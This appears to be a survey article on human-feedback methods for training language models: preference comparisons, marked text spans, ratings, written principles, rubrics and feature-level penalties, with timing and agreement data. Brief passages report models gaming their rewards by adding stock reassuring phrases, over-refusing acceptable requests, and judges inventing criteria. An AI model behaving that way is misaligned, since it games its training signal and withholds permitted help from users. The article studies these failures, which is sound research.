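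Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 points to every answer would leave the predictions unchanged.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model helps keep the text fluent. The reward model normally gives a score only at the end of an answer, so training again has to determine which parts contributed to it.

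Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It replaces the score with

r = β × ln(probability of the answer now / probability before training)

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, a common setting, DPO's formula gives only a 53% chance that the first answer is preferred, so training continues to widen the gap between them. DPO can also make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. This risk is higher when the two answers are nearly identical.

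### Seven minutes to compare, 36 seconds more to mark

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) collected both comparisons and marked passages on the same answers. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote two answers to each question.

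Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy" or "It misrepresents what the source actually says". They then chose the better answer. On average they marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer and 0.5 liked ones.

Llama then rewrote its own answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. An answer with five disliked passages therefore had six versions, including the original. Each version was paired with the next for training, with the later one treated as better, so 277 marked answers produced 1,303 pairs. An ordinary comparison can only teach the model to favour the better of two answers it already writes, whereas a rewrite may be better than both.

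The full protocol took 455 seconds per pair of answers, and the comparison alone took 419. Highlighting roughly doubled the time for most annotators of film reviews, but choosing between two long answers already requires close reading.

Even so, 36 seconds is very little time to mark ten passages and tick about 40 reasons. Annotators must have saved time elsewhere, perhaps by working out which answer was better while they marked the passages.

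On 100 items that all four annotators worked on, agreement was moderate for the comparisons (kappa 0.47) but negligible for the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the annotators were not actively disagreeing, since nobody had to mark every fault and an annotator might endorse marks they hadn't made. That is plausible, especially as the average marked passage was about 80 words long and could start or end in many places. Showing annotators each other's marks would have tested this explanation.

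### How much better were the trained models?

CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama in several ways and had people compare the resulting models' answers to 40 new questions. The table gives the models' scores under Elo, a rating system from chess, based on the choices of human judges and of a GPT-4 judge.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
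| Finished rewrites, as examples to imitate | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edit to each answer | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and finished rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced set | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

An Elo gap translates into a chance of winning:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The 169-point gap between stepwise edits and comparisons means that a human judge would prefer the model trained on edits about 73% of the time. This estimate is imprecise because the human scores come from only 263 judgements, about a dozen for each pair of models. The 95% interval for the gap is 4 to 247 points, or a 51% to 81% chance of winning. The gap from the model judge's 2,898 judgements is 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291, so the direction of the result is probably right.

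The cause is less certain, because the two methods started from different models. CH-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the finished rewrites before training it on edits, but they started comparison training from the original Llama. The extra step brought no gain by itself, as the second row shows, though it may still have helped the model learn from the edits. Running comparison training from the same fine-tuned model would have settled this.

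The methods also used different training objectives. The researchers tried four for each kind of data and kept the one that did best on separate questions. DPO, the standard method, did best for comparisons, but using it to train on the stepwise edits could make the model's output degenerate. A team that marked passages and then trained with DPO might therefore gain nothing from the marking.

The human time spent on the comparison arm is also unclear. The paper lists 277 pairs for it, but annotators saw answers two at a time, so 277 marked answers would come with only about 139 comparisons. If the arm used 277 pairs, collecting them took about 32 hours, against 18 hours for the marked answers, and marking did better with less human time.

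The experiment used a small model, and CH-Wang and colleagues don't know whether the method would improve a leading one. A stronger model should write better corrections, but annotators would find fewer faults in its answers.

### Why ten pairs are not ten comparisons

Counting pairs makes marking look far more efficient than these scores do. The full protocol yields 10.4 pairs in 455 seconds, one from the comparison and 4.7 from the edits to each answer. A comparison alone yields one pair in 419 seconds. By this count, marking produces pairs more than nine times as fast, though CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs.

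Training on all 1,303 edits instead of 277, nearly five times as many, raised the human-judged score by only 14 points, well within the margin of error. Edits to one answer share a question, an annotator and most of their text, so each further edit may teach the model less than a comparison of two new answers would.

The two kinds of pair also differ in what the human contributes. When someone compares two answers, either could win, so the choice carries up to one bit. In an edited pair the later version always wins, so the label carries no information. The annotator marked a fault and gave a reason for disliking it. Llama wrote the correction, and nobody checked that it was an improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate versions may be worse than the ones before them, because a half-edited answer can be inconsistent.

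Annotators may not need the full 455 seconds. Training on edits didn't use the comparison, so they could perhaps read one answer instead of two. They might also mark only the worst passage or two, though the evidence for this is mixed. Training on 277 edits drawn from the full chains scored 1620, while training on the first edit to each answer scored 1525. Neither result tests the idea directly, because the first edit fixes the earliest passage the annotator disliked, not necessarily the one that bothered them most.

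### Six minutes on one answer or on four

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) offers a cleaner comparison at equal labeling time. The same workers did two tasks on answers to factual questions. In one, they marked the errors in a single answer as irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unsupported claims, or missing information. In the other, they compared four answers to the same question, pair by pair. Each task took about six minutes per question, and each method used about 2,800 training questions, or roughly 280 hours of work.

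Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and rewarded the language model as it wrote. In one of their examples, the model is asked whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. It first writes that water takes longer to boil there, which earns 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for being false. Its next sentence correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there, which earns 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for being true. With one score for the whole answer, training would penalise both sentences.

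Another of their experiments isolates the effect of this timing. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using scores from Perspective, an existing toxicity detector. One version received a reward after each sentence, equal to the change in the toxicity score. The other received a single reward at the end. The sentence rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.19 to 0.08 with sentence rewards and to 0.13 with the single reward. Rewarding each sentence can therefore help even without more human feedback.

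On the factual questions, the model trained on marked errors made fewer errors of every kind than the one trained on comparisons. Workers judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Comparison training also reduced false claims, but it increased irrelevant and repetitive text.

Workers judging overall quality preferred the model trained on marked errors for 61 of 200 questions (30.5%) and the other model for 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. A gap this small could easily be due to chance.

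Overall quality was also hard to learn. The reward model trained on comparisons predicted workers' choices 57% of the time, only slightly better than chance, while the reward model for missing information predicted which answer was more complete 71% of the time. Those accuracies correspond, by the formula for noisy labels, to 0.015 and 0.13 bits per judgement.

Workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error started and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim. Wu and colleagues therefore trained on whole sentences or clauses instead of the exact marks, which removes most of the disagreement about boundaries and still shows the model roughly where the error is.

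Separate reward models also let developers change their priorities without collecting new feedback. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the average answer from 99 words or word fragments to 75, and made answers less complete and less accurate. Comparisons of overall quality already combine these priorities in whatever proportions each annotator used.

### Several judgements from one viewing

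Annotators can also judge each quality separately without marking passages. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed annotators two videos of a robot doing a household task and asked which was better on each of several criteria, such as speed or hygiene. The researchers supplied the criteria for some tasks, and the annotators wrote their own for others.

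Asking people to compare two videos on several criteria was, on average, about 1.85 times faster per label than asking for one overall preference, because people watch the videos once for all the criteria. In a task that involved moving toast to a plate, 295 pairs of videos produced 1,477 labels, or about five per pair. If the average speedup applied there, judging a pair on five criteria took about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference.

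The extra time seems worthwhile. On most tasks, Torne and colleagues collected enough overall preferences to match the number of labels, so the overall preferences took more annotation time in total. Robots trained on separate criteria succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 34% for those trained on overall preferences. One of the four tasks favoured separate criteria by design, because it tested whether the robot could put a cube in whichever bowl a person named. Without that task, the averages are 73% and 39%.

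Among those other three tasks, the gap was widest for the toast, at 70% against 10%. One video might show the robot touching the toast with its gripper, and another using the spatula but dropping the toast. Annotators had no consistent way to decide which was better overall, but could easily say which was more hygienic. Each of these success rates comes from only 20 trials.

The criteria also changed as the robots improved. Annotators first judged whether the robot had folded a pair of shorts at all, and later focused more on wrinkles and alignment.

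### Ratings against comparisons

Annotators can also rate each answer on a scale instead of comparing two. Many researchers expect comparisons to be quicker, because the annotator doesn't have to decide what a 4 means. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed eight people judging how well captions described images. Rating a caption from 1 to 5 took 10.2 seconds on average. Comparing two captions took 9.5 seconds, whether they described the same image or different ones.

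That is no clear advantage, and three of the eight people took longer to compare captions for different images than to rate captions. Comparisons take less time to decide but require twice as much reading. Minni and colleagues cite a study of paintings in which ratings took 27 seconds and comparisons took 10, so which method is faster probably depends on how long an item takes to view and how hard it is to score.

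A five-point rating can also carry up to 2.3 bits, while a choice between two captions carries at most one. At these speeds, the maximum is about 14 bits a minute for ratings and 6 for comparisons. But ratings were noisier. When Minni and colleagues converted each person's ratings into comparisons, agreement between people (kappa) was 0.69, compared with 0.85 and 0.78 for direct comparisons. Some of that difference may come from the choice of captions, since the pairs from different images differed in quality by an average of 2.6 points on the five-point scale.

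Ratings and comparisons may not measure the same thing. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected the two separately for the same chatbot answers. In 58% of 500 human comparisons, the choice didn't match the order implied by the ratings.

The figure overstates the conflict, because Bansal and colleagues counted "equal" as a verdict. Someone could reasonably give two answers 6 out of 7 each and still prefer one of them, but this would count as a mismatch. Mismatches were also more common when the answers were close in quality. Some of the conflict seems real, because annotators tended to give denser answers higher ratings but to favour accuracy when comparing answers.

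*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found much closer agreement. Annotators rated two answers for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much, and explained why. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. However, annotators gave both judgements in one sitting, which gave them reason to be consistent, and the researchers averaged several people's judgements. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

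Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each format of the data and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
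| Written reasons ending in a choice | 88.1 |
| The choice alone, by the same method | 90.0 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better". With strength included, comparisons did about as well as ratings. Using both helped a little, perhaps because comparisons separate answers that the ratings leave tied. Annotators have to read both answers anyway, so asking for a rating and a comparison should take little extra time, though Wang and colleagues didn't report timings.

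In the last two rows, the model reads both answers and writes its verdict. It did worse when it learned to write reasons as well as the choice than when it learned to write only the choice. Earlier experiments with explanations had a similar problem when training gave every word equal weight. Wang and colleagues also had only about 6,600 training pairs, with reasons in no fixed form. CH-Wang and colleagues instead used reasons as instructions for a rewrite, so the model didn't have to learn to imitate the annotators' wording.

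The format people use to judge the results also matters. Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models on feedback from GPT-3.5, one on comparisons and one on ratings, and used each to pick the best of several answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference, the comparison-trained model improved on the unaided model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

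This pattern makes CH-Wang and colleagues' result a little more convincing, because their judges made comparisons and still preferred the models trained on edits. It weakens part of Wu and colleagues' result, since workers counted errors with the same marking scheme used to train the winning model.

### What careful comparisons are worth

All these formats depend on how carefully people use them. In Wang and colleagues' data, kappa for direction and strength of preference was initially 0.49. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.84. Dropping pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.88. Discarding disagreements always raises kappa, so the final figure measures agreement in the remaining data, not the annotators' reliability. Annotators also spent time judging the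 discarded pairs.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether quantity could make up for poor comparisons. They gathered millions of existing pairs of answers from public datasets, many with labels written by language models. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their training data did not improve on the much smaller set they started with. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. Many discarded pairs had the wrong answer marked as better, and reversing those labels made the pairs useful.

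Human checking raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points in one round, while checking by language models alone raised it by 0.1. Giving the models similar examples already labelled by people added 0.9 points, so a person's judgement of one pair can improve the labels on many others.

Liu and colleagues also varied the information and tools that human annotators had. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on the type of task and what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 points under the full protocol. The full protocol required a search engine for factual claims and used a language model to run code, which makes it harder for a persuasive but wrong answer to be chosen.

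These gains are for equal numbers of pairs, and checking facts takes longer than giving an impression. If gains grew in proportion to the number of pairs, the full protocol would be the better use of time provided it took less than eight times as long per pair. That limit is very rough because each condition used a different set of pairs, and the sets differed by up to 0.6 points, more than the gain from unaided judgements.

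## Written preferences, principles and rubrics

A comparison covers only two answers, while a written preference such as "I like science articles but not finance" covers every article a person might see. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether people convey more in a fixed time by writing their preferences. They gave 388 people up to five minutes each to describe their taste in online articles, their view of when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or their idea of what an email address looks like.

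Some people wrote a paragraph. GPT-4 interviewed others by asking open-ended questions, asking yes/no questions or inventing examples for them to judge. In the task about articles, two more groups labelled real articles, which a program picked either at random or for variety. Each group had 19 to 31 people.

GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to a test of 16 articles, 28 situations or 54 possible addresses. Its score on each question was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it put "yes" at 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Li and colleagues recalculated the score after every minute, leaving out the time people spent waiting for GPT-4. They then used the area under the curve of score over time, which gives higher scores to formats that teach the model early.

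Open-ended questions did significantly better than either kind of labelling on articles. They also beat written paragraphs on articles and email, and roughly matched them on the ethics of theft. The advantage was smaller at the end of the five minutes and often not significant, so interviews mainly save time at the start.

Written paragraphs did worst on email, where they made GPT-4's predictions slightly less accurate than they were with no information. One person wrote that addresses should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted "user@domain.edu". People also overestimated how much they had covered. On articles, their average rating of their own coverage fell from 5.3 out of 7 to 3.9 after they saw the test. They found interviews no more demanding than writing, and found yes/no questions and examples less demanding.

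The results depend on which model asks the questions and which one reads the answers. In the conference version of their paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o. Open-ended questions still did better on articles but fell behind on email, apparently because GPT-4o gave too much weight to careless answers. Mixtral, an open model, sometimes interviewed people poorly. After one person mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, it asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the person asked to talk about running instead, it asked about running as preparation for emergencies.

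Training can improve the questions a model asks. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for questions that led to better answers later. The preferences came from simulated users, and the trained model's final answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

### Sixteen principles and 182,831 comparisons

An interview describes one person's preferences, but developers can also write down how a model should treat everyone. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to be harmless from 16 written principles. Unlike a rule that runs as code, a principle can use words like "ethical", because a language model interprets it. The method works as follows:

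1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harm, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The researchers show the model a principle picked at random and ask it to criticise its answer, then rewrite it. They do this four times.
3. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each prompt. A second model reads a random principle and estimates the probability that each answer is the better one.
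5. These probabilities replace human choices in training a reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

The second model produced 182,831 comparisons. At 30 seconds each, people would have needed about 1,500 hours to make them. Bai and colleagues don't report how long the principles took to write, but even 20 hours would be only 0.4 seconds of human time per comparison.

People still wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and a few worked examples, and they made 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. The principles replaced only the human comparisons of harmlessness.

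Crowd workers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human comparisons of harmlessness. But the test favoured the principles, because the instructions to workers had changed since the comparisons were made. The workers who made those comparisons had often rewarded evasive answers, while those who judged the final models had instructions to prefer answers that explained their objections. Principles are easier to update, since developers can rewrite a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons.

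### Where the extra information comes from

At one bit each, 182,831 comparisons would hold 182,831 bits. The principles hold far less. One is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. It is about 140 characters long, so at one bit per character it holds about 140 bits, and 16 principles of that length hold about 2,300.

The second model worked out its comparisons from the principles, the prompts and what it already knew. It had no other access to what the developers wanted, so for a given model and set of prompts,

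I(target; comparisons) ≤ I(target; principles) ≤ 2,300 bits

where the target is how the developers want the chatbot to behave. The worked examples raise this limit a little. Even so, only about 1% of the comparisons' capacity can be new information from the developers. The rest is noise or comes from the model's existing knowledge of what people mean by words like "ethical", which it learned from text that people had already spent time writing.

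If most of the content comes from the model, adding more principles on the same subject should make little difference. Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles and found that it had little effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were scored. They expected a larger set to make the answers more varied but didn't measure this.

A weaker model should also get less from the same text. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) gave models of four sizes the same yes/no questions about chatbot answers. The smallest model was right 44% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the others were right 68%, 75% and 94% of the time.

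### Rules narrow enough to check

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to specify exactly which requests a chatbot should refuse and in what style. Where their instructions had gaps, human annotators had followed their own habits. Some, for example, preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country.

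The researchers split their policy into propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response criticises the user". Rules then rank the combinations. For a request the chatbot should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above compliance. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and the total reward is

total = general reward + Σ wᵢφᵢ

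where φᵢ is a feature, usually one of these probabilities, and wᵢ is its weight. Fitting the weights means finding values that put answers in the right order with a margin of at least one point. Suppose the general reward model gives a polite refusal 1.5 and a judgmental one 2. A weight of −1 on judgmental language lowers the second score to 1, which gives the right order but a margin of only half a point. A weight of −1.5 gives the full margin.

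Models wrote the example answers used to fit the weights. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the wording of the questions. For comparison, they trained another model on about 27,000 human ratings, covering four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. The table shows how researchers judged the results.

| Safety training | Avoided disallowed content | Answered acceptable requests | F1 |
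|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the two percentages with equal weight. A developer who cared much more about disallowed content would choose the model trained on human ratings. The model trained with rules also scored only 1.3 points higher than the model without safety training.

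Mu and colleagues also trained a model with the human ratings cut to 518 answers. It did slightly worse than the rule-trained model on both measures. This test nearly compares the methods at equal human effort, but it used different annotators and left out the time spent writing propositions and adjusting prompts.

Human ratings can also fail to convey clear instructions. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on the ratings refused every acceptable request in their test, because the data contained too few refusals with low scores. They had to fix the data before making the comparison.

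### A separate rubric for each task

A rubric for a single task lists what an answer should contain, usually with a weight for each item. Such rubrics are useful in medicine because the same few rules can't describe a good answer to every question. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, has rubrics written by doctors. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 doctors from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench.

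A model can write the rubric instead. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes giving a model a question and a reference answer, then asking it for four kinds of criteria: essential, important, optional and pitfall. The rubric then serves as a reward for training. A person may supply only the reference answer, which the model treats as a guide rather than a complete list of what a good answer needs.

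Rubrics can also help when a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the answer is right. It also cites an experiment in which using answer checks for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone.

### Eighteen minutes of a clinician's time

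Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, recorded how long experts took to write rubrics. Twenty clinicians worked on 823 cases for a system that turns recorded medical appointments into notes. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, chose the best and worst of three to five notes, and wrote weighted criteria. A language model then scored notes with

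score = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how well the note meets criterion i. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a note that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and misses the third scores 65.

The researchers accepted a rubric only if a model applying it scored the clinician's best note above the worst in all three scoring runs. Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and just over half passed. The rest did not consistently reproduce their own author's verdict. Each accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes on average, including the time spent on failures. The study used only 1,646 of them, two per case, which raises the average to 33.5 minutes per rubric used.

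The system went through seven versions, and each wrote ten notes per case. Every rubric could therefore score 70 notes.

| Notes scored with one rubric | Clinician time per note, all accepted rubrics | Clinician time per note, only rubrics in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7 minutes | 33.5 minutes |
| 10 | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 70 | 15 seconds | 29 seconds |

If a clinician could score a note directly in two minutes, a rubric that took 17.7 minutes would save time from the ninth note onwards. But 70 scores from one rubric are less informative than 70 separate judgements. The typical rubric had five criteria. If none of them covers a drug allergy, all 70 scores may fail to reflect it, and scoring more notes with the same rubric won't reveal the omission.

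The two clinicians assigned to a case often disagreed. In the first four versions, their rubrics ranked about three quarters of pairs of notes in the same order, ignoring ties and going by the rank correlations that Shah and colleagues report. Rubrics from OpenAI's model o3 agreed with the clinicians' on about 70% of pairs. In the last three versions, agreement between the two clinicians' rubrics fell to about 70%, while agreement between o3's rubrics and theirs rose slightly to about 72%.

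Shah and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to better notes, which are harder to rank. They also believe the model's rubrics improved, but the same model wrote all of them, and the change in notes could have caused the small rise. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and another on avoiding repetition, so any two rubrics had something in common. Canvas Medical, which makes the system, paid for the study.

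A model-written rubric cost $0.02, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, the model calls needed to apply a rubric cost an average of $0.27 per report. Experts who checked 12 of the reports by hand had to make about 300 judgements per report, each of them twice.

### The criteria that models leave out

The clinicians' study suggests that model-written rubrics are nearly as good as human ones, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a large gap in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge. In many pairs, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators wrote yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The table shows how often models chose the answer that people preferred.

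| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

A human rubric raises the information in a Gemini 3 Pro verdict from 0.03 to 0.33 bits, according to the formula for noisy labels. Writing more criteria didn't help the models. Across five generation methods, the models' rubrics included 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the models' criteria matched no human criterion.

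The missing criteria often concerned whether the task was possible. One user asked for code to convert every SQL database query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The human rubric required the answer to admit that handling every case is unrealistic. The model's rubric required particular software libraries, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The model's rubric rewarded an answer for inventing a rate and doing the arithmetic correctly, and penalised the answer that asked for the real rate.

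The two studies can both be right. A model can work out most of what a medical note should contain from the transcript and patient history, while Zhang and colleagues chose many prompts with unstated requirements. They also selected pairs intended to mislead judges, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary prompts, and newer models may have narrowed it. In the clinicians' study, a model only had to agree with experts as often as the experts agreed with each other.

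People and models can share the work of writing rubrics. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a senior auditor wrote example rubrics, a model extended them to other tasks, and accountants revised the results. Auditors spent a little over 1,100 hours on the whole benchmark. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests models on editing presentations, six experts spent about 150 hours correcting rubrics that models had drafted.

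People working with a model may also reveal criteria they wouldn't have thought of in advance. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) describes a system that builds rubrics from such exchanges. These rubrics caught about as many failures as human-written ones in writing tasks, and 17.9% more in data visualisation.

### When a good rubric gives a bad verdict

A model judging answers can also misapply a correct rubric. Zhang and colleagues studied one prompt that called for a screenplay about a real professional quarterback. One answer was a screenplay about a fictional player. The other wasn't a screenplay, and it named a real player but put him in college football. The judge noted that both had failed an essential requirement, then picked the first because it met four of the five criteria. In another case, both answers met every criterion, and the judge invented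 a new one to break the tie. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating essential criteria from desirable ones and stating the weights.

A model trained on written criteria can also learn to satisfy them in ways nobody intended. When Bai and colleagues trained their chatbot for too long, it began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to harmful prompts. It could also be too harsh. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did training on probabilities instead of all-or-nothing choices.

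A general reward model can make up for some of what the rules leave out. When Mu and colleagues removed the reward model's score and used only the rules to reward answers to safety prompts, the chatbot refused acceptable requests slightly more often.

The risk is greater when one model writes the answer, the rubric and the verdict. Tayal and colleagues cite evidence that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. *C2* (2026) reports that a reward model became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written. It proposes training the judge on both helpful and misleading rubrics so it learns which to trust. This training needs only ordinary preference comparisons, and it made an 8-billion-parameter model as accurate as one using rubrics from a model four times its size.

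### Rubrics against millions of comparisons

*Open Rubric System* (2026) compares a rubric-based judge with the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. The rubric system averaged 89.4 on four benchmarks, against 84.3 for the best Skywork model, but it used a model with 235 billion parameters, while the Skywork model had 8 billion. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the rubric system scored 82.6, still higher than the Skywork version built on the same model, which had trained on 26 million pairs.

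The number of pairs is a poor guide to human time, since language models labelled many of them. The rubric system's model had also learned from human feedback before anyone gave it a rubric. A fair test would give two groups of experts the same number of hours, one to write rubrics and one to compare answers, then train copies of the same model on each group's work.

### From comparisons back to principles

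A language model can also propose principles that would explain a set of human choices, a method known as inverse constitutional AI. If a model that reads only these principles can predict new choices by the same people, the principles have captured something about their preferences.

The test needs a baseline because the model could have guessed many of the choices anyway. Suppose it predicts 70% of new comparisons correctly without the principles and 80% with them. If both answers are equally likely to be chosen, its predictions carry 0.12 bits per comparison without the principles and 0.28 with them, so the principles add 0.16 bits. The remaining 0.72 bits of each choice are noise or something the principles don't cover.

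People can help by explaining some of their choices. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o proposed criteria after reading 90 samples. Separately, three engineers reviewed 30 samples from each dataset and wrote detailed reasons for their preferences, and a model merged these reasons into general criteria. Writing reasons takes more time per choice, but it can show why the engineers preferred an answer when several explanations fit the choice.

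A short list of criteria may not suit every prompt. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a system that keeps a larger bank and selects the most relevant criteria each time, so the bank can grow while the text applied to any one answer stays short. The system fits a weight to each criterion, looks for comparisons that are difficult to judge with the current bank, and revises the bank to handle them.

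Zhang and colleagues' results suggest how much information a few sentences can convey. Gemini 3 Flash chose the preferred answer 56% of the time without a rubric, 75% with two human-written criteria and 85% with up to eight. That is about 0.01, 0.20 and 0.40 bits per verdict, so each of the first two criteria added roughly three times as much information as each later one. But annotators wrote the criteria separately for each prompt, and a text meant to cover every prompt would have to leave most of them out.

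## Human judgements on a model's internal features

A written principle only helps if the model can follow instructions. A classifier that sorts biographies by profession can't be told to ignore gender, so someone has to find the internal features that carry gender information and turn them off.

An instruction to ignore a feature is most valuable when the data can't show that the model should ignore it. Suppose that every professor in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. More labels from the same source can't show whether a classifier should rely on gender or occupation. An instruction to ignore gender settles the question, and provides one bit of information if the two options were equally likely beforehand. Edited biographies could also settle it, but each would take minutes to write.

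Real data can have the same problem. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model meant to prioritise pneumonia patients. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had received better care. More records from the same hospitals would probably have shown the same pattern.

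### Penalising inputs that a person rules out

Ross and colleagues' method lets a person mark the parts of each example that should not affect the answer. Training then minimises

loss = −Σ y log ŷ + λ₁ Σ (A × ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term penalises wrong answers. In it, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the predicted probability of each class. In the second term, x is a single input, such as a pixel, and A is 1 if the person marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities, summed over the classes, change when the input changes slightly. The third term penalises large weights (θ). Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 and λ₂ to 0.0001 in most of their experiments.

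Suppose a classifier scores biographies as a × profession + b × gender. Profession is +1 for academic wording and −1 for nursing wording, and gender is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. A male professor scores 2 whether a and b are both 1, or a is 2 and b is 0. Either way the classifier gives an 88% probability that he is a professor, so the first term is the same for both. The ordinary weight penalty is lower for the classifier that uses gender, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². If the annotator has marked gender as irrelevant, the second term adds 0.58 × λ₁ to that classifier's loss and nothing to the other's, which easily outweighs the difference in weight penalty.

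These marks cover evidence the model should ignore, whereas the annotators of film reviews highlighted evidence it should use. Ross and colleagues chose irrelevant inputs because the model's sensitivity to them has a clear target, close to zero. Nobody knows in advance how sensitive a model should be to a relevant input, and a confident model may barely react to small changes in one.

The method was tested on small coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners matched and three pixels in the top row all differed. Images in the other class broke both rules. Neural networks consistently learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made them learn the top-row rule instead, but this took about 1,000 marked images, or 50 if every training batch included marked images. The marks were the same on every image, so a person could have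 given them all in one sentence.

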